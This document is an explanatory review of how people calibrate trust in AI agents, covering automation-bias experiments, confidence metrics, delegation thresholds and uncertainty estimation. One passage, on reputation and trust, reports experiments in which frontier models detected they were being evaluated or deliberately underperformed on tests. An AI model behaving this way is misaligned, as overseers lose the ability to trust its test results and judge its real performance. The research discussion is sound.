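# Trust calibration between people and AI agents

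## What it means for trust in an agent to be calibrated

A person's trust in an automated system is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs. The idea comes from research on autopilots, alarms and industrial control rooms. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, credits it to a 1987 paper by Muir. Researchers now apply it to AI agents, systems that pursue a task over several steps by calling tools and acting on the results. The principal is the person or organisation that an agent acts for and that decides how far to rely on it. Calibration does not depend on the agent's quality, since a principal can correctly expect little of a poor agent or misjudge an excellent one.

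*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example of a software engineer who wants a coding agent to fix an error in an authentication service. Before delegating the task, she asks another agent running on the same model how likely the fix is to succeed, and it estimates 72%. The estimate is 78% during the work and 92% after a review of the finished patch. A reviewer instructed to look for bugs still estimates 85%, but the patch fails.

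One failed patch that was given an 85% or 92% chance of success is weak evidence of overconfidence, since some such patches should fail. There is stronger evidence from a set of 100 demanding software repairs, where reviewing agents running on GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but only 35% of the patches worked.

The phrase "trusting the AI" conflates four things in this story. Capability is what the agent can do, and tests usually express it as an average success rate, here 35 in 100. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably the agent does what it can do, and an average success rate doesn't show this. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random equally often. The engineer could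 work comfortably with the predictable agent by doing the tasks it fails at herself, but she would have to check everything the random one did.

Trust is the engineer's belief that the agent will do the task properly and her willingness to depend on it. Reliance is what she does, whether that is merging the patch unread, checking it, overriding it, or never delegating the job.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

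Much later work takes its distinction between trust and reliance from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on how people use automated systems. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. They borrow a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow.

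Circumstances often prevent people from matching their reliance on an agent to their trust in it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect how much people rely on an agent. A deadline could make an engineer merge an agent's patch despite her doubts, while a company rule could make her read every line of a patch she is sure about.

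Reliance is therefore weak evidence of trust, but researchers often use it as the measure. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) noted that many studies concerned with system performance define or measure trust as reliance or compliance. Similarly, Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, distinguish calibrated trust from appropriate reliance but note that researchers measure both in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often a person follows the AI's prediction. That count doesn't show whether the person trusted the AI or was just in a hurry.

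### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three properties to describe how well trust fits a system. One of them, calibration, is the correspondence between a person's trust and the system's capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust.

Resolution is how sensitive trust is to differences in capability. Suppose the coding agent succeeds on 90% of one-line fixes and 10% of changes that span many files, but the engineer expects 50% and 45%. She is right to trust the agent more with one-line fixes, but her estimates differ by only 5 percentage points when the actual success rates differ by 80.

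Specificity concerns what the trust applies to. An engineer whose trust has high functional specificity trusts the agent to write tests but not to touch the database, while a user with less specific trust has one opinion of the whole product. Lee and See add temporal specificity, meaning that trust should also follow changes over time and between situations. A new model release or an unfamiliar codebase, for example, should change that trust.

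Trust can be calibrated on average and lack the other two entirely. If an agent succeeds at 35% of its jobs, an engineer who expects every job to succeed about a third of the time is right on average but may be wrong about almost every individual job. The useful target is therefore trust that matches the agent's performance on each task.

It is hard to measure whether trust matches capability, because trust has no natural unit. Lee and See plot the two on the axes of a graph, with calibrated trust along the diagonal, but a trust rating of 5 on a seven-point scale can't be directly compared with a success rate of 35%. An experimenter can ask people to estimate the agent's success rate, which measures their belief about the agent but not their willingness to rely on it, or fall back on counting how often they rely on it.

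Benk and Sokol object more fundamentally that calibration assumes somebody can judge whether the system's output was correct, that the benchmark doesn't change, and that everyone already agrees on what the decision is about. In their example, a hiker asks an AI tool which path to take as a storm comes in. The tool recommends the shorter path, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on wet ground and injures their head. The recommendation was correct in that the path was shorter, but that doesn't settle whether following it was a good decision.

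They accept that calibration is a useful idea for well-defined problems, but object to applying it more widely. That seems right, and it means the idea suits some of an AI agent's tasks better than others. A software fix with a good set of tests is close to well defined, though a patch can pass the tests and still not be the change the engineer wanted. A request to improve a company's pricing is much less well defined, and there may be no agreed "actual performance" for trust to match.

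Even where calibration makes sense, it does not guarantee a better result. The National Academies cite experiments that conflict on this point. They also cite an explanation for some of the conflict, which is that calibrated trust makes no difference when the person's performance and the machine's are highly correlated. If both fail on the same tasks, the person gains nothing by knowing when to take over.

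### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

Both too much and too little trust in automation can lead to failures. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the potential benefit. The standard names for these failures come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is over-reliance on automation, and disuse is its neglect or underuse. They also used the term abuse for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must then work with it.

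They found that disuse commonly starts with false alarms, often because designers ignore how rare the target event is. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of faults but also sounds on 1% of checks where nothing is wrong, and faults occur once in 10,000 checks. Then about 100 of every 101 alarms are false. An operator who learns to ignore that monitor is responding sensibly to its alarms, but will still miss the real fault.

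The best-studied form of misuse is automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes Mosier and colleagues' definition, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This leads to omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the system failed to flag it, and commission errors, where a person follows a wrong automated directive.

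*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates flew a basic flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka's team told these participants that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always correct. Over 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong directive on six others.

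Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while participants without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives, although the correct reading was on the screen. They relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated its accuracy. When Skitka asked them how often its directives were right, their average answer was about 82%, and the true figure was 94%.

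Participants with the aid tracked no better than those without it, so the tracking scores don't support the explanation that busy people were saving their attention for the joystick. The aid did improve overall accuracy, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 without it, so refusing to use it would also have been a mistake.

Skitka's next experiment tested some obvious remedies for omission and commission errors. Adding a second crew member or printing "Verify" beside each directive did not significantly reduce either kind of error. Telling participants that they must verify directives did not clearly help either. Explaining the two errors in advance cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but left omission errors unchanged. The participants were students working for course credit, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere.

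Experience makes people less likely to follow wrong AI advice, but does not remove the tendency. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers invented the product and chose how often it erred, so the results show how radiologists respond to apparent AI advice, but not what error rate to expect in a clinic.

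A related problem is complacency, meaning poor monitoring of a system that seems to be working. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. People often delegate in order to do something else, so such competing tasks will be common among principals.

### Two things to calibrate

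So far, calibration has meant how well the principal's trust matches the agent's performance. The word has a second meaning, from forecasting, that concerns only the agent's confidence, which is the probability of success that the agent, or a method applied to it, assigns to a task. Confidence is calibrated when it matches the actual success rate. For example, the agent succeeds at 80% of the tasks that were assigned an 80% chance of success.

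An agent's confidence can be well calibrated even when a person's trust in the agent is not, and the reverse is also possible. If the coding agent's numbers are perfectly calibrated but the engineer never looks at them, or reads 60% as "probably fine", and merges everything, her trust is too high. The reviewing agents' confidence averaged 73% when only 35% of patches worked. An engineer who had kept a tally of which patches survived could discount those figures and expect about a third to succeed. Her trust would then be calibrated on average, even though the agents' confidence was far too high.

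An agent's calibrated confidence produces calibrated trust only if the principal sees it and believes it. A principal who believes overconfident numbers will trust the agent too much. Even when trust is calibrated, the principal's reliance on the agent can fail to match it, as happened in the flight simulator.

### How to score an agent's confidence

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) frames the two properties that matter as questions. The question for calibration is "When the system is confident, is it correct?", and for discrimination it is whether confidence can separate success from failure. Rabanser and colleagues use three measures for these properties, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of agent metrics, repeats those measures.

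Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. The evaluator sorts tasks into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of tasks:

ECE = sum over bins of (tasks in bin ÷ all tasks) × |success rate − average confidence|

An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero is a perfect score, but the result depends on the binning. With a single bin, ECE only compares average confidence with overall accuracy, so large errors in opposite directions cancel out.

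AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success got higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 1 means every success ranks above every failure, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so halving them all would leave it unchanged.

The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting your honest probability gives the best expected score. If the true chance of success is p and the stated confidence is c, the expected penalty is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when c equals p. Rabanser and colleagues report one minus ECE and one minus the Brier score, so that higher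 is better throughout.

Now take an agent that succeeds on 35 tasks out of 100, and vary only the confidence it attaches to them.

| Confidence attached | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% on every task | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.5 |
| 73% on every task | 0.38 | 0.372 | 0.5 |
| 90% on 30 tasks (27 succeed), about 11% on the other 70 (8 succeed) | 0 | 0.098 | 0.86 |
| 99% on the same 30 tasks, 80% on the other 70 | 0.51 | 0.429 | 0.86 |

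The agent that gives every patch a 35% chance of being correct is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the engineer decide what to check. If she accepts any 30 patches unread, she should expect 19 or 20 to be broken. The agent that gives 30 patches a 90% chance and the other 70 an 11% chance has the same capability and also has an ECE of zero. With this agent, she can accept the 30 high-confidence patches, expecting three to be broken, and spend her time on the 70 that contain the other 62 failures.

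The Brier score does reflect the difference. All four agents start from 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275, the best score possible for someone who knows only the overall success rate. Miscalibration adds to that figure, and sorting tasks into groups with different success rates subtracts from it, by about 0.130 here. The starting figure depends on the mix of tasks, so comparing Brier scores across benchmarks can be misleading. An agent that succeeds on 5% of tasks and gives each one a 5% chance of success scores 0.0475, better than any agent in the table, even though it has no discrimination.

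The 99%-and-80% agent is very poorly calibrated, but its ranking is as good as the well-calibrated agent's. A principal with records of past outcomes could learn to read its 80% as "probably broken". Statisticians do this formally by rescaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to observed success. This rescaling corrects the numbers but keeps their order, so it cannot improve discrimination.

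Kaddour and colleagues ran into this limit. Rescaling lowered the ECE of their GPT-based patch reviewer from 0.42 to 0.01, but its AUROC was 0.58, with a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.70 that includes chance (0.5). Much like the agent that attaches 35% to everything, the rescaled reviewer gave confidences that were right on average but nearly useless for deciding which patch to open.

Better discrimination seems attainable. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports that its method achieved an AUROC between 0.775 and 0.846, depending on the model, on SWE-bench Verified, a different set of software repairs. The tasks and models differ from those in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, so the gap between the two results doesn't measure progress alone.

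These comparisons depend on how AUROC scores ties, where a success and a failure have the same confidence. The usual AUROC gives half a point for a tie, as does the table. The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print gives no credit for a tie, which would lower the 0.86 to 0.74 and the 0.5 to zero. Ties are not rare in practice. Kaddour and colleagues found that estimates from Gemini 3 Pro clustered near 100% whether the agent succeeded or failed.

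### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show when relying on an agent is worthwhile, given success rates and potential losses that must come from elsewhere. Tests of capability and reliability measure the performance that trust should match, but only for the tasks they include. Scores for an agent's confidence show whether its confidence estimates track its successes. They don't measure trust, because no principal takes part. Experiments with people can establish what causes a change in reliance, usually on small tasks where the experimenter knows the right answer. Usage records cover real work, but they seldom show whether the output someone accepted was sound. Accounts of particular failures can show how trust and performance came to differ, but provide little evidence of how often that happens.

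## When a principal should rely on an agent, in theory

An engineer can fix a bug herself, delegate it to an agent and check the patch, or delegate it and merge the patch unread. Decision theory compares these options by their expected value, which depends on p, the chance that the agent succeeds, and on what a success, a failure and a check are worth to her.

### From costs to thresholds

Suppose the engineer gains 100 from a correct patch, loses 400 from a broken one she doesn't notice, and gets 0 from a broken one she catches. Checking a patch takes 20 off her payoff and catches 90% of the broken ones. Doing the job herself nets 30. These numbers are illustrative, and the method works with any others.

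Delegating without checking: 100p − 400(1 − p) = 500p − 400

Delegating and checking: 100p − 20 − 0.1 × 400(1 − p) = 140p − 60

| Chance of success (p) | Do it herself | Delegate and check | Delegate unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | **30** | 10 | −150 |
| 0.77 | 30 | **47.8** | −15 |
| 0.90 | 30 | **66** | 50 |
| 0.97 | 30 | 75.8 | **85** |

The principal should do the job herself when p is below 90/140 (about 0.64), delegate and check when p is between 0.64 and 340/360 (about 0.94), and merge unread only when p is higher. She should therefore still check the patches of an agent that succeeds nine times in ten. Merging them unread is better than doing the work herself, so if she compares only those two options, she will skip a check that is worth 16 per patch.

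The upper threshold comes from a simple rule. Checking pays when

chance of failure × share of failures caught × cost of a missed failure > cost of checking

Here that means a failure chance above 20/360, or 5.6%. The rule doesn't depend on the value of a success, assuming she never rejects a sound patch.

Now suppose she believes p is 0.97 when it is really 0.77. She merges patches unread, expecting 85 per patch, and gets −15. Checking would have earned her about 48, so she loses about 63 per patch because of her false belief. The opposite mistake does much less harm. If she believes p is 0.77 when it is really 0.97, she checks patches she could have merged unread and loses about 9 per patch. Distrust does more harm when it stops her from delegating at all. If she believes p is 0.50 when it is really 0.97, she does everything herself and gives up 55 per job.

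Some false beliefs about an agent's reliability do no harm because they don't change the principal's decision. An engineer who believes that 70% of an agent's patches are correct, when the true figure is 90%, checks every patch, but she should do that at 90% too. Expected calibration error doesn't capture this, because it counts a 20-point gap the same whether or not it changes the decision.

The derivation assumes that she knows her payoffs, cares only about their average, and catches the same share of failures on every task. It also assumes that she abandons a job when she catches a broken patch. If she instead does the job herself for the usual 30, the checking range widens to between about 0.56 and 0.95.

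### Relying too much, and relying on the wrong things

The thresholds apply to each task separately, so the engineer benefits from knowing which tasks have a high p. The agent from the previous section succeeds on 35 tasks in 100. If its confidence is 35% on every task, she does all 100 herself and earns 3,000. If its confidence is 90% on 30 of them and about 11% on the rest, she delegates and checks the 30, does the other 70 herself, and earns 4,080. Both sets of confidence values are perfectly calibrated, and she earns the extra 1,080 entirely because the second set separates the tasks the agent is likely to get right from the rest.

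*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) builds this distinction into a measure of how well people use AI advice. In its setting, a person makes a prediction, sees the AI's recommendation, and chooses which of the two to submit. The person's reliance level is the share of disagreements in which they go with the AI. Cases where the two agree don't count, because we can't tell whom the person followed.

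The framework compares the person's score with two reference points. The baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following their own judgement, whichever is higher. The benchmark is the score of an ideal reasoner who sees each case and both predictions, and picks the prediction more likely to be right. The gap between the baseline and the benchmark is the most that combining the person and the AI can add.

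Guo and colleagues then ask how well the ideal reasoner would do if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. That score splits the person's shortfall in two:

Reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the person's reliance level) ÷ gap

Discrimination loss = (best score at that level − actual score) ÷ gap

Discrimination here means the person's ability to tell good advice from bad. The AUROC in the previous section measures how well a confidence score separates the two.

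Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right on 90% of the first 50 questions and 30% of the other 50. The person would get 60 right by always following the AI (the baseline) and 80 right by following it only on the first 50 (the benchmark).

| How the person follows the AI | Expected correct | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
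|---|---|---|---|
| On the right 50 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| On 70, including the right 50 | 72 | 0.4 | 0 |
| On 50 chosen at random | 50 | 0 | 1.5 |
| On 70 chosen at random | 54 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The person who follows the AI on a random 50 cases relies on it exactly the right amount, but scores 10 points lower than someone who always follows it. Advising them to trust the AI a bit less would not help.

Guo and colleagues found that this matters in practice when they reanalysed three published experiments. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers did not improve results, and Bansal's team suspected that they made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues agreed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this lowered their accuracy very little. Most of the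 loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal reasoner gained almost nothing by using their judgments as well as the AI's, so the experiment could hardly have shown a person and an AI doing better together than the AI alone.

The main analysis may overstate the discrimination losses, because its ideal reasoner learns from the experiment's own data. Nearly every question in that data is unique, so the reasoner comes close to knowing the answers in advance. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this gives an upper bound and report that a coarser method, which groups similar questions, supports the same conclusions.

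Their framework also rules out a common definition of appropriate reliance, under which a person should accept AI output when it is correct and reject it when it is not. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, uses that definition and measures it with two rates: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. The definition treats bad luck as bad judgement. An engineer who merges patches unread at p = 0.97 will merge a broken one about three times in 100, and the definition counts each of those as over-reliance, even if merging unread was the right decision given what she could know and how much work checking would have taken. The two rates are still useful to her, because she needs an estimate of the share of incorrect output she catches, which is the 90% in the derivation above.

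Researchers have not settled on a definition of appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the experimental literature, argues that researchers still confuse measures of how much people rely on AI with measures of whether they rely on it appropriately.

### Why calibrated confidence may not be enough

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that showing a person the AI's confidence can fail to help them tell good output from bad, even when the confidence is perfectly calibrated and the person is rational.

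In one model, a person makes a yes-or-no decision about a yes-or-no outcome. She has some confidence of her own, then sees the AI's confidence, then decides. She is rational in this model if her decisions are monotone, meaning that higher confidence, whether hers or the AI's, never makes her less willing to act. The model also assumes that her own confidence is informative, so outcomes she feels surer about happen at least as often. A theorem shows that in infinitely many situations that meet these conditions, every monotone way of deciding is worse than the best possible one.

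Suppose, for example, that the engineer must either merge the agent's work unread or do the job herself, so that merging is the better choice when p is above 430/500, or 0.86. The agent reports a confidence of either 50% or 85% on each of 100 tasks, and the engineer feels either doubtful or sure about each one.

| Agent's confidence | Engineer's own view | Tasks | Patches that work |
|---|---|---|---|
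| 50% | Doubtful | 60 | 30 (50%) |
| 85% | Doubtful | 20 | 19 (95%) |
| 85% | Sure | 20 | 15 (75%) |

Of the 40 tasks the agent rated at 85%, 34 succeed, so it is perfectly calibrated. The engineer's instinct is also sound overall, since 75% of the tasks she feels sure about succeed, against 61% of the rest. But among the tasks the agent rated at 85%, the ones she doubts succeed more often. Perhaps she feels sure about code she knows well, and that code has few tests.

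Her best policy, which earns 3,900, is to merge the 20 patches that she doubts and the agent rates highly, and to do everything else herself. No monotone policy, however sensible it looks, can earn this much, because it would have to merge the patches she doubts and refuse the ones she is sure about at the same agent confidence. Merging all 40 highly rated patches earns 2,800. The best monotone policy is to ignore the agent, which earns 3,000.

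The agent's 85% is an average over two groups that the engineer can tell apart and the agent can't. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose to fix this by aligning the agent's confidence with the person's. Confidence is aligned if, whenever both the person's and the agent's confidence are at least as high in one case as in another, success is at least as likely in that case. They show that a monotone policy can then be optimal, and that small violations of alignment cause only a limited loss. With the engineer's payoffs, the loss is at most 715 times the size of the violation, so she could lose up to about 7 per task from a violation of 0.01.

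One way to get alignment is to calibrate the agent separately at each level of the person's confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the agent would report 95% for the highly rated tasks that the engineer doubts and 75% for those she is sure about. Merging everything above 86% then earns the full 3,900. The agent has to ask how confident she is before it reports its own confidence, and it needs enough past outcomes at each level of her confidence to estimate the success rates.

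The theorem shows that calibrated confidence can fail in this way, but not how often it does. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for the problem in 15,063 predictions by 471 people on four tasks, such as recognising a city from a photograph. People assisted by the AI outperformed the AI alone only on the task where confidence was best aligned. Four tasks that differ in many other ways are weak evidence, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez say that readers should treat the conclusion with caution.

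In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) had 703 people play a card game; 302 of them supplied data for the recalibration. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, then saw an AI's confidence and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in all three main groups, but the researchers varied the alignment by skewing which cards the players saw. Among players whose first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups ended on the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group.

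Recalibrating the AI for the worst-aligned group raised the rate of best guesses by only about 0.02, and the evidence for that gain was weak among players who had started with a wrong guess. So alignment seems to matter, but recalibration recovered only a small part of the loss from misalignment. It cut the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, and the paper suggests that a finer correction or more data would help more.

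The theorem applies to a single yes-or-no decision, not to an agent that works through many steps with a person who may intervene at any of them. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect that extending their analysis to sequences of decisions would be much harder.

### How the task changes the trust it needs

So far the payoffs have been fixed, but they vary greatly between tasks. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), lists eleven characteristics of a task that bear on how to delegate it. Three correspond closely to terms in the derivation. Criticality is how bad a failure would be. Reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects, which also determines how much is lost in a failure. Verifiability is how hard and expensive it is to validate the result.

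Changing one number at a time in the engineer's example shows what each does to the thresholds.

| Kind of task | Do it herself | Delegate and check | Delegate unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | Below 0.64 | 0.64 to 0.94 | Above 0.94 |
| Easy to undo (a failure costs 40) | Below 0.50 | Never | Above 0.50 |
| Impossible to undo (a failure costs 4,000) | Below 0.90 | 0.90 to 0.994 | Above 0.994 |
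| Easy to verify (a check costs 2) | Below 0.51 | 0.51 to 0.994 | Above 0.994 |
| Hard to verify (a check catches 30%) | Below 0.86 | Never | Above 0.86 |

If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, a principal should let it draft emails unsupervised but shouldn't let it delete databases, even with a check, though she may trust it equally in both cases. An easy check lowers the trust she needs to delegate but raises the trust she needs to skip the check. When checks are poor, she must choose between doing the job herself and relying on the agent without checking. In this example, a check that catches less than about 36% of failures is never worth making.

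Tomašev and colleagues draw from this a design rule they call contract-first decomposition. A principal should delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely, and should otherwise keep splitting the task until a test or proof can verify each part. They add that delegation has overheads, such as writing the specification, so small, routine jobs may not be worth delegating.

A principal can also adjust how much authority an agent has. Tomašev and colleagues suggest graduated authority, where an agent with little track record works under spending caps and mandatory oversight, and a proven one works with little intervention. For high-stakes systems, they want permissions that last only as long as the task and, where appropriate, need human approval. Limits like these reduce the damage a failure can do, so a principal needs less confidence in an agent before delegating to it.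 A principal can set them even without being able to find out how good the agent is.

Tomašev and colleagues separate trust from reputation. Reputation is an agent's public record, while trust is the principal's own judgement of the agent for a particular task. An agent can build a good record by accepting only easy jobs, and that record is weak evidence of how it will do on a hard one. The agent's chance of success, p, may also change when the principal stops checking. They cite experiments in which frontier models detected that they were being evaluated, or deliberately underperformed on tests. If an agent works more carefully when it expects a check, its success rate under checking overstates how well it will do unchecked.

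Some of the numbers in the derivation can come from ordinary record-keeping. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI agents, asks a team to keep a register of what it has delegated and why, to set aside time for validation, and to record error rates, review times and how often reviewers accept faulty work. It also warns that pressure for productivity pushes teams only toward more delegation, so a team should be able to take work back from an agent without stigma.

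The person who checks an AI's work is often not the one who bears the consequences of a failure. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to delegate and how carefully to check, and an institution that is affected by the results. In the default settings, the worker succeeds on 75% of tasks and the AI on 65%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the institution gains 14 or loses 12. The institution also gives the worker's effort 30% as much weight as the worker does.

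If doing a task costs a worker 3 and the worker is too bad at spotting errors for checking to be worth the effort, doing the task is worth 1.5 to the worker and passing on the AI's output unread is worth 3.1. Switching from doing the task to passing on unread output lowers the value to the institution from 6.6 to 4.9. A worker who is much better at spotting errors will choose to check, which raises the value to the institution to about 9.2. Huang and colleagues also show that workers switch abruptly from one way of working to another, so a tiny change in a worker's ability or in the AI's can end checking altogether.

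In this example, the institution loses even though the worker's trust in the AI is perfectly calibrated. An organisation that sees its staff merging unread work therefore shouldn't assume that they misjudge the agent, because they may just have little to gain from checking the work.

### Should calibrated trust be the goal?

Benk and Sokol raise a more basic objection. The derivation above starts from a list of options, outcomes and payoffs, and they argue that many real decisions have no such list. They use decision theory's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, someone can list the possible states and their consequences, and the probabilities are known or can be found out. In a large world, the states and consequences are themselves unknown and perhaps unknowable. Benk and Sokol note that Savage, a founder of expected utility theory, thought it "ridiculous" to apply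 the theory to large worlds.

They argue that relying on an AI is only one way to cope with uncertainty. People also adopt rules, act on presumptions until something goes wrong, or take small reversible steps and put off the larger question. Calibrating trust means judging whether a delegate is trustworthy enough for the job, which assumes that delegating was the right strategy.

Another difficulty is that the benchmark can change. Suppose an agent's report on a company's pricing persuades the managers to care about profit margins instead of market share. The report is excellent by their new standard, but it may be a failure by their original one.

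Finally, Benk and Sokol say that the hard part of a decision is often working out the goals and alternatives, and that choosing is nearly trivial once that is done. In trust experiments, researchers do this work in advance, which turns large-world problems into small-world ones that people don't actually face. Benk and Sokol make the same complaint about Guo and colleagues' framework, which they say works well only because the decision problem is already settled. They would like AI systems to help people structure a decision and choose a strategy, with the person and the system working through the uncertainty together.

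The best reply is that choosing among the strategies they list still requires judging how far to trust the agent. A manager deciding whether to delegate the pricing project or proceed in small steps has to guess how well the agent would do. Small steps also fit the derivation, since they make failures less harmful and so lower the trust that each step needs.

Large-world projects also contain small-world parts. In the pricing project, someone can verify whether the agent pulled the right sales records and whether its estimate of last year's demand matches what customers bought. The managers can calibrate their trust in the agent on those parts and choose between margin and market share themselves. Contract-first decomposition makes this split systematic, although it doesn't help with the parts that nobody can verify.

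Benk and Sokol's alternative also has a measurement problem. They would judge a decision by whether its structure reflects the person's goals and whether the strategy was appropriate, but they admit that people find it hard to call a decision good when it ends in a head injury. Someone also has to judge whether the structure was right, and if the person's goals are shifting, the reference point for that judgement is no more stable than the one for trust.

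This reply supports calibrated trust as a goal for the parts of a task whose results can be checked, but not as a standard for all of a principal's dealings with an agent. How much this limit matters depends on how much of the work people give to agents is large-world, which Benk and Sokol do not estimate.

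## How uncertainty is estimated over a task with many steps

A principal who merges an agent's patches unread only when the agent is at least 94% likely to succeed needs an estimate of that likelihood for each task. Methods for making such estimates are called uncertainty quantification. Researchers developed most of them for question answering, where a language model gives one answer and someone marks it right or wrong. An agent fixing a bug, however, may read twenty files, edit three and run the tests twice before it produces a result that can be marked.

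### Estimating confidence in a single answer

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. This works even when the principal can reach the model only through a company's interface, and it adds only a few words of output, so an agent can attach a figure to every action. The figures tend to be round numbers that are too high. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that this overconfidence can get worse over many steps. The paper adds that confidence in an action depends on how a website or database will respond, which a model's training may not have prepared it to predict.

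Another method uses the model's token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each token it could write next. Anyone with access to these probabilities can combine them into a score for the whole answer without running the model again. Multiplying them gives longer answers lower scores whether or not they are right, since 20 tokens at 95% each give 36% and 200 give about 0.004%. Averaging their logarithms reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A variant shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score.

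Token probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, which matters less when an agent writes at length and could word a correct command in many ways. Most frontier models also do not consistently provide these probabilities, as *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out.

A third approach is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. Semantic entropy compares the answers' meanings instead of their wording. Suppose an engineer asks a model ten times what is causing a login error. Seven answers give the session timer as the cause, two give the password check and one gives the database, all in different words. A second model groups two answers together if each implies the other, which produces groups of seven, two and one. In its simplest form, the entropy is the sum over groups of share × log₂(1 ÷ share),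 where share is the fraction of answers in the group. Here it is about 1.16 bits. It would be zero if all ten answers meant the same thing and 3.32 if no two did. A method that compared wordings would give 3.32 here, even though most of the answers mean the same thing.

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model makes every time, because ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero. It can be calculated from the model's text alone, but ten samples take ten times as much compute as one. An agent that samples ten candidate actions at each of 50 steps generates 500 actions to take 50. Running the whole task ten times takes about as much compute, and the runs may differ because a website changed rather than because the model was unsure. It is also harder to tell when two actions mean the same thing. As Lin and colleagues note, two different database queries can return the same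 result, while identical calls to a web service can return different results if something changed between them.

Someone with access to the model's internals can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether an answer is right. The probe learns from answers already marked right or wrong, and running it at every step then takes very little compute. Some experiments have found signs of an error in the activations before it appeared in the text. Most principals don't have this access, though. Lin and colleagues reviewed 120 papers and found none that tested whether a probe trained on factual questions can predict if an agent's actions are correct over a long task.

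Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers instead of a probability. To build sets that contain the right answer 90% of the time, a researcher takes questions with known answers, scores each right answer with the model, and finds the cutoff that about 90% of those scores meet. For a new question, the set contains every answer whose score meets the cutoff. KnowNo, a robot planner that Lin and colleagues describe, acts if the set contains one action and asks for help if it contains several. The method can use any of the scores above, and the choice of score determines how much model access and computation it needs.

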